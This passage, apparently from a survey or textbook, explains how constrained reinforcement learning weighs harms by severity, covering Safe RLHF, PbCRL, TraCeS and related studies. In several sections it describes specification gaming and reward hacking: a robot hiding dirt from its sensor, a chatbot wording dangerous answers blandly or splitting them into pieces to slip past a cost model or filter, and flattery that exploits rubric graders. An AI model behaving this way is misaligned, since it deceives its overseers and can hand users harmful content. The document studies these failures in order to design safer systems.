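In practice, researchers seem to choose weights by trial and error. All eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards had adjusted them until the car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may suit only the algorithm and training time used in those trials. Knox and colleagues accept changes when the designer has learned something about what she wants by watching the agent. If the robot's behaviour makes her realise that spilled medicine is worse than she thought, she should raise the weight on spills. But the weight no longer measures severity if she raises it only because training then runs more smoothly.

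### When people disagree

Suppose the head nurse thinks an injury is as bad as 1,000 scuffs and the facilities manager says 20. The average of their views depends on how the designer expresses them. If she averages 1,000 and 20, an injury is as bad as 510 scuffs. If she instead averages the fraction of an injury that one scuff is worth, 0.001 and 0.05, she gets 0.0255, which makes an injury as bad as only about 39 scuffs. The geometric mean, √(20 × 1,000) ≈ 141, gives the same answer either way, so it is a better choice if she has to average. It still gives the two of them equal influence, and she may want to give the head nurse more because the nurse looks after the patients.

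Large surveys don't remove this kind of disagreement. Nomura and colleagues' weights correlated strongly with the global ones, but the weights for 55 of the 226 comparable conditions differed by more than a factor of two. Many injuries scored higher in Japan, while mental disorders tended to score lower. Some of the differences probably come from the survey itself, since the Japanese weight for a moderate acute infection (0.424) is higher than the weight for a severe one (0.242). Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues (2014) describe in *Review of disability weight studies* how such studies differ in whom they ask, how they describe each condition and how they turn answers into numbers.

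The designer may not need to resolve every dispute. In the hospital, every injury weight above 6 led to the same policy under a budget of 0.1, so the nurse and the manager could have kept their views. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends making sensitivity to the reward definition a main part of the analysis. If small changes produce very different policies, it argues, the specification has a problem, and researchers shouldn't simply pick one. The paper also warns against representing a strict clinical prohibition only as a large penalty, because the trained policy may then violate the prohibition when the reward is high enough.

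If a dispute does matter, the designer should settle it before she sees which policy benefits. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) found that a judge model scoring answers for several groups at once can change the weight it gives each group from one answer to the next. Its method fixes the weights once for each query, before scoring any answers. It gives more weight to people whose demands are harder to satisfy, which the paper presents as an approximation, not the only correct choice.

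Few studies, if any, seem to ask people for severity weights and then train an agent on them. Diabetes research offers an example of the first step. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* describes how 330 clinicians ranked two-week glucose records from 225 patients, and how researchers fitted a single risk score to the rankings. The score is a tool for doctors, and it reflects clinicians' opinions rather than patients' later outcomes. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) comes closer to the training step by learning a separate reward for each group affected by a decision. It assumes that everyone reports their preferences honestly, but a hospital department that knew how the weights worked could exaggerate the harms it cared about.

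### Harms that nobody listed

Any harm missing from the list has a weight of zero, however bad it is. The hospital's designer may think of walls, trays and injuries but forget that the robot can wake patients at night or block an emergency team. She can also describe a listed harm too narrowly. According to Nomura and colleagues, researchers revised some descriptions in the global survey after criticism, for instance by adding incontinence to the description of spinal cord injury, and the weights moved in the expected direction.

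Adding more items can cause the opposite problem, double counting. If she penalises both collisions and repair bills, the same dent counts twice. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting such items into parts that don't overlap, such as harm to people, damage to other objects and repairs to the vehicle. They are more doubtful about penalising any effect on the surroundings, which researchers have proposed for cases where nobody can list every item. Such a penalty may discourage useful behaviour as well as harm, since a robot that opens a door for a nurse also changes its surroundings.

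## Learning severity from human judgments

A designer who can't list every harm in advance can show people what the robot did and train a cost model on their judgments to predict how harmful they would find a behaviour. People find it easier to compare two behaviours than to score either one, so most cost models learn from comparisons. The resulting costs depend on how reliably people agree that one behaviour is worse, which is not the same as how much worse it is.

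### From comparisons to costs

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. If C(A) and C(B) are the costs of two behaviours, then

P(people judge A worse than B) = σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

| Cost of A minus cost of B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who judge A worse | 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% | 99.9% |

Training infers the costs from the judgments. The network scores both behaviours, and training adjusts it to reduce −log σ(C(worse) − C(better)). The loss is 0.31 if the network gives the worse behaviour a 2 and the better one a 1, and rises to 1.31 if those scores are swapped.

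Comparisons don't determine which behaviours have zero cost, but safe/unsafe labels can. The designer imagines a behaviour on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0, and treats the label "unsafe" as a judgment that the real behaviour is worse than the imaginary one. For a behaviour with cost C, the loss is −log σ(C) if it is labelled unsafe and −log σ(−C) if it is labelled safe. A cost of 2 corresponds to a prediction that 88% of annotators would call the behaviour unsafe.

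### Safe RLHF

This combination of comparisons and labels comes from language-model training, where *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used it to put a limit on harmful answers. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked answers to the same question twice, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness.

The researchers repeated the process three times on Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find new questions it handled badly. They lowered the limit on average cost from 0 to −3 after the first round. A score of −3 corresponds to about a 5% chance of an "unsafe" label, so the model's answers then had to be well inside the safe region on average.

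On the test questions, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed penalties instead of the moving multiplier, and none did as well on helpfulness and harmlessness together. Replacing the cost model with a plain safety classifier improved harmlessness much less. Certifiable Safe RLHF later got better results from a classifier, but with different training data and a different penalty.

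These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Alpaca-7B initially gave harmful answers half the time and current models don't. But later work still builds on the cost model. Du and colleagues save memory by training a language model directly on cost comparisons, without a separate cost model, though they still derive their method from the Bradley–Terry formula.

The judgments were noisy. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time, compared with 61.65% when a single ranking covered both safety and helpfulness. If all pairs were equally hard and each worker judged independently, 66.53% agreement would mean a worker gave the more common answer about 79% of the time. The three cost models ranked 74% to 76% of test pairs correctly, which may be close to the highest accuracy possible with such noisy labels.

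### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A CMDP limits average cost, and two cost scales that rank every behaviour identically can give different averages. Suppose hospital staff compare pairs of delivery rounds, each with at most one incident. Only 73% judge a round with a scuff worse than a clean one, because some don't mind scuffs, but 99.9% judge an injury worse than a scuff. If a clean round has a cost of 0, the Bradley–Terry model gives a scuff a cost of 1 and an injury a cost of 1 + 6.9 = 7.9.

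Now take route B, where the robot injures a patient on 5% of rounds, and a budget of 0.5.

| Cost scale | Clean round | Scuff | Injury | Average cost of always taking B | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's weights | 0 | 1 | 50 | 2.5 | no |
| Learned from comparisons | 0 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.395 | yes |

The learned scale orders every pair correctly. But the robot can still take B on every round, injuring five patients per 100 rounds, and λ falls to zero because the average cost is under budget.

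More annotators wouldn't fix this. For the model to learn a cost of 50 for an injury and 1 for a scuff, a gap of 49, only about one judgment in 2 × 10²¹ could rate the scuff as worse. Once practically everyone agrees that an injury is worse, their answers provide no further information about how much worse it is.

Safe RLHF also compressed large costs by adding 0.01 times the squared score to the training loss in the second and third rounds, to keep the scores stable. If training used only the safe/unsafe labels, this penalty would hold an answer that everyone calls unsafe at a score of about 3, whether it explained shoplifting or bomb-making. The comparisons can still push the bomb-making answer higher, but the penalty grows as the score rises.

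Comparisons can reveal how much worse one harm is than another if people compare bundles of harms. Suppose the cost of a round is the sum of the costs at each step, and staff judge one injury worse than 49 scuffs but not as bad as 51. These two answers put the cost of an injury at about 50 times that of a scuff. The designer could have asked the head nurse the same question directly. Learning the ratio from comparisons would also require training data that includes rounds with about 50 scuffs, which a working robot rarely produces. Cost models for chatbots score each answer as a whole, so they have no step costs to add up.

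### Heavy tails and the dead zone

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) make the most direct attempt to correct these averages with Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. They argue that true costs in control tasks are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few episodes have totals far above the rest. One accident tends to lead to others, since a robot that has just hit an obstacle is probably still among obstacles. Costs learned with the Bradley–Terry model are roughly symmetric, so their average is too low. In 5,000 sampled episodes of a navigation task, the true average cost was above the limit, but the learned average was below it.

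PbCRL adds a dead zone to the loss for unsafe episodes, which changes from −log σ(C) to

−log σ(C − δ)

where δ is a positive margin. An unsafe episode now has to score well above δ, not just above 0, before training stops pushing it upwards. With δ = 1, an unsafe episode with a score of 0.5 gets an upward push of 0.62 instead of 0.38. The loss for safe episodes stays the same.

A second addition rewards the cost model for spreading out its scores. It subtracts

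ζ · Var(C) / H

from the loss, where Var(C) is the variance of the scores in a batch, H measures how mixed the comparison labels are, and ζ is a small constant. The reason is practical. If all episodes have nearly the same cost, the policy gets little information about which actions to avoid. On the navigation task, the term raised the final reward from 20.7 to 23.4 at almost the same cost, but a value of ζ ten times larger made training unstable and cut the reward to 6.5. The term favours spread whether or not people's judgments support it, so it is an aid to learning and not a measurement of severity.

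The cost model trains on 18,000 labelled queries before policy training and 2,000 more during it. During policy training, δ also adjusts until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

The following table compares PbCRL's results on three navigation tasks with those of a plain Bradley–Terry cost model and PPO trained on the true cost. Each cell gives average reward, then average true cost.

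| Task (cost limit) | True cost known | Plain Bradley–Terry | PbCRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 24.3 / 27.0 | 23.4 / 18.5 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 4.1 / 41.9 | 3.2 / 34.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 | 8.7 / 37.5 |

PbCRL gave up some reward but met all three limits, while the plain model met none. The Button task also confirms that accuracy is a poor guide to safety, because the plain cost model was slightly more accurate there (82% against 80%) but its policy exceeded the limit by a quarter. The difference was smaller on three walking robots with a limit of 5. The plain model slightly exceeded the limit on two of them, and on the third it met the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL.

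In these control tasks, a script generated the labels from the true cost. Every violation in the Safety-Gymnasium tasks had a cost of 1, so the heavy tail there comes from episodes with more violations, not more severe ones. The experiments therefore show that PbCRL estimates the average number of violations better, but they don't test whether it can learn that one violation is worse than another.

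Real annotators would also make mistakes. Li and colleagues measured how far the learned distribution of costs was from the true one when some labels were wrong. On the Goal task, the distance for PbCRL was 16.8 with clean labels, 36.8 with 10% noise and 82.8 with 30% noise. For the plain model it was 42.7, 60.1 and 79.6, so PbCRL's advantage disappeared at 30%. Perhaps 21% of the crowdworkers' answers for Safe RLHF were in the minority, which would put their noise level between 10% and 30%.

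### The language-model test

Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, using the human judgments from Safe RLHF. They trained the model with each method and had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare its answers before and after this training.

| Training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
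| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

PbCRL won more often than Safe RLHF on harmlessness, 82.1% against 76.5%, without becoming less helpful. The result is encouraging, but the two methods' average costs are almost equal, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the dead zone from that of the variance term. A win rate also measures how often an answer is less harmful, not by how much, so a model could win 82% of comparisons and still give the most harmful answer in the test.

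### Severity or caution?

The dead zone probably doesn't recover severity, because it uses the same margin for every unsafe episode. Li and colleagues prove that, under the safety loss alone and from the same starting point, the margin raises the cost of every unsafe episode. High costs therefore become more common, which they describe as a heavier tail. But adding a constant to every unsafe cost would have the same effect without making grave harms any more distinct from minor ones.

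In the hospital, the margin would make scuffs and injuries less distinct. Suppose staff label rounds with either one as unsafe, and the margin raises both costs by δ. The learned costs start at 1 for scuffs and 7.9 for injuries, and the budget is 0.1.

| Margin δ | Scuff | Injury | Scuffs per injury | Best policy | Injuries per 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 50% A, 50% C | 0 |
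| 1 | 2 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 22% B, 78% C | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6 | 12.9 | 2.2 | 16% B, 84% C | 0.8 |

As before, the robot prefers the scuffs on route A to the injuries on route B only if the cost of an injury is more than six times that of a scuff. A margin of 1 lowers the ratio to below six, so the robot starts injuring patients. A margin of 5 makes the robot more cautious, so it takes the harmless route C in more rounds, but it takes B in the rest. This simple case ignores the comparisons, which could widen the gap between the costs again, but the margin itself does not favour the right ratio.

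On the Goal task, raising the margin δ from 1 to 2 cut the true cost from 18.5 to 16.5 but moved the learned distribution further from the true one, so that reduction came only from added caution. Li and colleagues also tried adding caution to the plain Bradley–Terry model by lowering the cost limit from 20 to 18, 15 and 10, and report a worse trade-off between reward and safety than with PbCRL. A moderate margin therefore seems to do more than tighten the cost limit, at least on a task where all violations are equally bad.

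### What accept/reject labels reveal

Staff may only have time to mark each round acceptable or unacceptable, not to compare rounds. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) infers a cost for every step from such labels, without access to the true cost or the limit behind them. It assumes that once an episode contains a violation, it stays unacceptable.

1. A network reads the episode step by step and gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. The product of the factors is the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable.
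2. Training adjusts the factors until the products match the accept/reject labels.
3. The cost of a step is minus the logarithm of its factor, and an ordinary algorithm with a multiplier limits the average total.

If the factors in a three-step episode are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the predicted probability that the episode is acceptable is their product, about 0.49. The costs are the factors' negative logarithms, 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02, so nearly all the cost comes from the second step. If the designer requires 90% of episodes to be acceptable, the budget is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. A policy whose average cost per episode is within this budget also meets the 90% requirement if the predictions are accurate, because the average of the logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average.

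In the main results, TraCeS stayed within the cost limit of 25 on all eight tasks, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes per task. A simpler method given equally little information used 6,000 or 12,000 labelled episodes and met the limit on three tasks, though it earned more reward than TraCeS on two of those. A script again supplied the labels. In a small additional study, a person labelled 100 episodes per training run according to whether a simulated robot fell over, and TraCeS had fewer violations than the alternatives.

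Low and colleagues describe the learned costs as surrogates for the true costs, not as the true costs recovered. A step's learned cost depends on how strongly the step predicts rejection. If staff reject every round with a bruise and every round with a broken wrist, both events can get the same cost. The learned cost also tends to peak at the step where the running total of true costs crosses the limit. In a round with 26 scuffs and a limit of 25, the last scuff would tend to get the highest cost even though it is no worse than the first.

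In principle, accept/reject labels contain some information about severity. Suppose staff reject a round once its total harm exceeds that of 25 scuffs. If they accept five dropped trays but reject six, a tray must be as bad as 4.2 to 5 scuffs. If they reject every round with an injury, an injury must be worse than 25 scuffs, but the labels would be the same whether it was as bad as 26 or 26,000. Such labels are therefore least informative about the most severe harms. Designers need a more exact weight for injuries if they want to trade them off against other harms, but not if they ban them outright. Low and colleagues suggest graded scores or ordered severity levels as future work.

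### Datasets with severity levels

Severity labels already exist for chatbots. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) published *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled for 19 categories of harm and three levels of severity. The levels depend on how many people the harm affects and what it takes to recover from it. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict the level.

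| Level | Typical harm | Share of such answers the classifier identified |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | brief and slight, to individuals, who recover without outside help | 47% |
| Moderate | usually illegal; serious for individuals or limited for groups; needs professional or government help | 85% |
| Severe | widespread and lasting, often to groups; needs national or international resources | 64% |

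The classifier predicted the presence of harm better than its severity. It separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy but put more than a third of the severe answers in another class. A cost model that made the same errors would underestimate the harms that contribute most to the average.

The definitions are more useful than bare numbers because annotators can check whether a harm needs outside help. But the definitions also group unlike harms together. Serious harm to an individual counts as moderate, so helping someone commit a murder could get the same label as helping with a burglary.

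Disagreement among annotators is part of the difficulty. Ji and colleagues report that combining human and AI annotation made labels more consistent than those of an earlier dataset, but that differences between people still led to inconsistent harm categories. More consistent labels aren't necessarily more accurate, because an AI annotator can repeat the same misjudgment thousands of times.

Ji and colleagues also don't use the severity levels in the formula that trains their cost model. As in Safe RLHF, the formula uses comparisons and a label of +1 for harmful or −1 for harmless, so a minor and a severe violation get the same label. A designer could give each level its own margin, so that a severe answer would have to score far above a minor one. This would correct the main weakness of a uniform margin, but she would have to choose the three margins herself, because the levels are only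 ordinal.

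## Whether severity weights become a new proxy objective

A designer who chooses severity weights or margins will get some of them wrong, and training favours behaviour that benefits from the mistakes. Ray et al. recorded this objection when they proposed constrained learning as a standard. Critics said that a badly specified cost can make an agent unsafe just as a badly specified reward can, so constraints are "simply moving the alignment problem around". He et al., who searched for a cost function automatically, agree that costs are as hard to design as rewards. Like a reward, a cost function is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants, and the two can diverge under optimisation.

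### Prohibitions and goals

Ray and colleagues replied that any technique for learning rewards from people can also learn costs. They also conjectured that separating "do"s from "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a robot that switches to assembling a different product may need a new reward, but the cost for striking a person still applies.

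Later work supports the claim about transfer better than the claim about learning. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of inferring what an expert avoids. One infers a penalty to add to the reward, and the other infers a separate cost function. Suppose a route through an unsafe spot earns a reward of 2, a safe route earns 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.1 on the unsafe spot explains this choice because it lowers the unsafe route's reward to 0.9. If the unsafe route earns 2.1 in a new environment and the safe one earns 0.9, the same penalty leaves the unsafe route ahead, at 1.0 to 0.9. A learned ban on the spot would rule out that route in both environments.

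Yue and colleagues tested this on four small grid maps. They raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to values between 2 and 15 and made movement less predictable. Agents with the transferred penalties then entered forbidden cells, while agents with the transferred costs learned to avoid them. But the penalties were easier to learn. The bound on the number of samples needed is 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for costs as for penalties, where γ is the discount factor on later rewards. With γ = 0.9, it is 100 times as large.

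The safety guarantee also needs a budget of zero. With a positive budget, a learned cost only discourages the unsafe action, and a new environment can offset this. Yue and colleagues still find costs better than penalties here because costs are less sensitive to changes in the reward. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that two tasks can share limits even though no single penalty produces the right policy in both. A constrained learner avoids this by finding a new λ for each task.

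A graded cost also carries its ratios between harms into new tasks, and an error in a ratio can stay hidden until the task changes. With a budget of 0.1, the hospital robot avoided injuries at every injury weight above 6, so a designer who used 50 when the right weight was 500 would not have noticed the error. Suppose the robot then starts carrying emergency blood, which raises the reward for the main corridor, B, from 12 to 60. B now earns 54/2.5 = 21.6 more reward than C per unit of measured cost, while A still earns 20, so the robot takes B on 4% of rounds. It injures one patient every 500 rounds on average. At the right weight, the cost is 0.002 × 500 = 1, ten times the budget, whereas a ban on injuries would have kept the robot out of B in the new task too.

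Bans learned from demonstrations can also fail to transfer. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) reported that learned constraints worked for agents with different bodies and rewards. But *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods learn the situations in which the demonstrator can no longer avoid failing, rather than the failures themselves. For a car driving among trees, these situations include every position and speed from which it will inevitably hit a tree. A heavier robot needs more room to stop, so a ban learned from a light robot would leave out some situations in which the heavy one is already bound to crash.

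### The selection effect

Suppose a behaviour of type i earns reward r_i and causes harm of true severity s_i, to which the designer has given the weight w_i. When the budget is tight, the agent does best with the behaviours that earn the most reward per unit of measured cost, r_i/w_i. Let e_i = w_i/s_i, so that e_i = 0.5 means the weight is half what it should be. Then

r_i / w_i = (r_i / s_i) · (1 / e_i)

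The first factor is the reward per unit of real harm, which is what the designer wants the agent to compare. The second makes harms more attractive to the agent when their weights are too low. Each unit of measured cost corresponds to 1/e_i units of real harm, so these low weights also lead the agent to exceed its true budget.

Take three harms that each have a true severity of 10 and earn a reward of 1, and a budget of 10.

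| Weight | Reward per unit of measured cost | Times the budget allows it | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |

The agent uses its whole budget on the first harm and does 20 units of damage, twice what the designer allowed. Her weights are slightly too high on average, at 11.7. An agent that split its budget equally among the three harms would do only 11.7 units of damage, so most of the excess comes from the agent's choice of harm. The effect is smaller if the first harm can occur only a limited number of times. If it can occur only once per episode, the agent uses the remaining 5 units of its budget on the second harm, and the total damage is 15 units.

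Longer lists of harms make the problem worse, because the lowest of many noisy weights is likely to be further from its true value. Suppose all harms offer the same reward per unit of real damage, and each weight is wrong by an independent random factor that falls between about 0.6 and 1.65 two thirds of the time.

| Kinds of harm | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical true harm, as a multiple of the budget | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 |

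There is a limit to the damage. If no weight is below 1/k of its right value, then

s₁N₁ + s₂N₂ + … ≤ k · (w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + …) ≤ k · d

so the true harm is at most k times the budget. Weights that are too high can cost the agent reward, but they can't raise this ceiling.

Binary costs don't avoid the selection effect. If an injury is really as bad as 50 scuffs, giving both a cost of 1 underweights injuries by a factor of 50. With a budget of 0.1, this led the hospital robot to do 25 times the permitted harm. With any injury weight from 10 to 250, which is within a factor of five of the true value, the robot would have injured nobody. Equal weights can therefore be a much larger error than a noisy guess. At a budget of zero, neither error has any effect.

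A learned cost model has a separate error for every behaviour, not just for every kind of harm, so training has far more underestimated costs to exploit. Models that compress the costs of the gravest harms are especially vulnerable. Underestimation also occurs when a network predicts future costs during training. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, identify these low predictions as a key cause of constraint violations. They add a cost when the agent returns to risky regions it has already encountered, which significantly reduced violations while keeping performance comparable to that of existing methods.

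### Harms with no weight

A harm with a weight of zero has an infinite reward per unit of measured cost. If nobody gave the hospital robot a cost for blocking a fire door, it will block one whenever that saves time, however high λ rises. Binary costs and separate limits fail in the same way. Raising the weights on listed harms can make things worse, because unlisted harms become relatively more attractive.

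*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows how a cost can close loopholes that the designer knows about. A simulated robot has to clean four dirty cells on a five-by-five grid. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, so throwing a rug over dirt earns as much as carrying it to the bin. Trained on this reward alone, the robot covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each covering and 1 for still holding dirt at the end, with a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost. The final policy covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt.

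Any dirt that disappears from the sensor's view must be under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot. Osei proves from this that

sensor's gain = deliveries + cost

In the final run, the robot gained 3 points on the sensor with 2 deliveries, so its cost was 1. It had covered nothing, so it must have ended the episode holding dirt it had never delivered. The cost removed the concealment but not all of the gaming, although Osei claims to have eliminated gaming. Osei also drew half of each training batch from demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the result doesn't show what the cost achieved by itself. The equation holds because the grid offers only two ways to cheat and the cost covers both, but nobody could list every way to cheat in a hospital.

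### Behaviour that looks milder than it is

A chatbot can also exploit a grader that underestimates a harm on the list. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. Such a model would presumably underestimate the harm of a dangerous answer written in bland language, so training would teach the chatbot to sound bland.

A graded cost rewards each improvement in this disguise, while a binary cost gives no reward until the disguise works and then removes the whole penalty. Suppose a grader scores harm from 0 to 1, and the binary cost is 1 for any score above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Rewording that lowers an answer's score from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the graded cost by 0.3 but leaves the binary cost at 1. If a second rewording lowers the score to 0.4, the binary cost drops to 0, but the graded cost is still 0.4.

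Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested the binary case in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. Without training a model, their system samples N answers to a prompt, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining answer with the highest reward score. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

Drawing more samples can make the system much more likely to return an unsafe answer that the filter missed. Suppose 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. With N samples, the chance that the system returns one of them is at least 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. A filter that is rarely wrong can therefore still fail almost every time, because the system selects the answer with the highest reward among those that pass.

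In the main experiment, Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers from a small language model for each of 714 adversarial prompts and used Llama Guard 3 as the filter. A separate classifier labeled each answer as safe or unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe answers at N = 1 | Unsafe answers at N = 256 | Of these, cases where an unsafe answer outscored a safe one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7 points |
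| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3 points |

Both rows used the same filter and the same sampled answers, so the difference comes from how the reward models ranked the answers. Searching harder made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. A filter that is adequate for one reward model can therefore be inadequate for another. These percentages aren't exact rates of real harm, because the classifier that labelled the answers can make mistakes.

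### Many small violations in place of one large one

An agent can also split a harm into pieces that each receive a low cost. Suppose a grader assigns a cost of 50 to a chatbot's complete instructions for making a poison. The chatbot could instead spread them over ten answers that each look like ordinary chemistry. If each answer gets a cost of 1, the total cost falls to 10, but the user can still make the poison.

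A binary cost has the same weakness when every piece falls below the threshold, because the total cost is then zero. If every piece counts as a violation, ten pieces incur ten times the cost of one complete answer. This discourages splitting but encourages the agent to put as much harm as possible into a single violation.

Replacing one large harm with many small ones is sometimes acceptable. A robot that scuffs walls to avoid injuring patients is doing what the designer intended, as long as the scuffs together are less bad than the injuries. It becomes a problem when the small harms together are worse than the sum of their severity weights implies. Grading the whole conversation or delivery round makes the combined harm harder to miss, but it gives the learner less information about which step to change.

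### Experiments on overoptimisation

Most experiments on heavily optimising an imperfect training signal have used rewards as the signal. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied language models trained against a learned reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that optimising too far against the learned model can eventually lower the score from a better, "gold-standard" reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this over-optimisation and notes that studies often plot performance against how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

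In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed using a constraint to prevent reward over-optimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts their method as a baseline. It first trains a model without the constraint and compares its scores with those of a gold-standard model to find the point beyond which higher scores no longer reflect real improvement. A multiplier then keeps training near that point. The constraint corrects a faulty reward here only because the researchers had a better measure to compare it with.

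More recent studies use rubrics, lists of weighted criteria that a language model checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a weak checker, which agreed with a panel of reference models on 76% to 82% of judgments, and a strong one, which agreed on 92%. Models exploited the strong checker less, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that this checker had newly credited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models exploit such checkers through flattery, self-praise and long answers. It also provides a testbed in which researchers can give the checker a known bias and test whether the model learns to exploit it. Both papers tested only rewards, not constraints.

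There is less evidence about costs. Osei tested a cost with two binary terms, Wachi and colleagues a pass/fail filter, and Yue and colleagues learned costs for forbidden cells. The closest result to overoptimisation of a numerical cost comes from Li and colleagues' navigation tasks, where agents trained on a plain learned cost exceeded the true limit, but every violation there had the same true cost. The selection effect follows from the mathematics of the budget, but it still lacks a direct test because none of these experiments let an agent choose among several harms with different errors in their severity weights.

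More accurate constraint costs wouldn't fix a flawed reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit its reward. The paper's method discounts uncertain rewards and assumes that any constraints are correct, so it does not correct errors in severity weights.

### Remedies for wrong weights

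The simplest remedy is to choose weights from the high end of the plausible range. This helps with the selection effect only if the designer raises the uncertain weights more than the others, because doubling every weight leaves the ratios unchanged and has the same effect as halving the budget. Repair bills may establish the cost of a scuff to within 20%, while estimates of an injury's severity range from 20 to 1,000 scuffs, so she should set the injury weight near 1,000 scuffs. Indifference tests can show whether even that is too low. The disadvantage is that the robot may give up a lot of reward, or cause many more scuffs, to avoid a small risk of injury.

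A statistical safety margin doesn't account for errors in the severity scores themselves. The high-confidence test that Chittepu and colleagues use allows for the chance that the test prompts were unusually easy. But it relies on scores from a cost model they trained themselves, so an answer that this model wrongly scores as mild would also pass.

A designer could instead train several cost models and use the highest score for each behaviour. If three models each miss a certain kind of harm 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But models trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, which the agent can still exploit. According to the titles of two papers cited in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), ensembles of reward models help, though they "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Few studies,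 if any, seem to have tested ensembles of cost models.

Wachi and colleagues limit how strongly the system can favour particular answers. If a share κ of the answers that pass the filter is unsafe, the chance of returning an unsafe one is at most

κ + √((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

C measures how concentrated the final choice is. It is 1 if the system keeps the original proportions among accepted answers, and higher if it strongly favors some of them. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the limit is about 11%, however many answers the system samples. The limit caps the effect of the filter's errors without correcting them, and the cautious method isn't always safer. With the Skywork reward model at N = 256, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the highest-scoring answer.

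Finding the errors requires an audit with judgments that training never used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends held-out human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. The rubric study with the reference panel suggests a useful measure for severity. It weights newly credited criteria by importance and calculates the share that the panel rejects. A hospital could similarly calculate how much of a reduction in severity-weighted cost independent reviewers reject. If training lowers the measured cost from 0.5 to 0.1, but the reviewers put the new policy's cost at 0.3, half of the apparent reduction is false.

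The reviewers have to examine what the trained policy does, since a cost model can be accurate on its own training examples but wrong about the behaviours that the policy's training has selected. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that happens once in 500 rounds, they must review about 1,500 rounds. If the designer trains repeatedly against the reviewers' scores, those scores become another target, so she needs to keep some of their judgments out of training for the final check.

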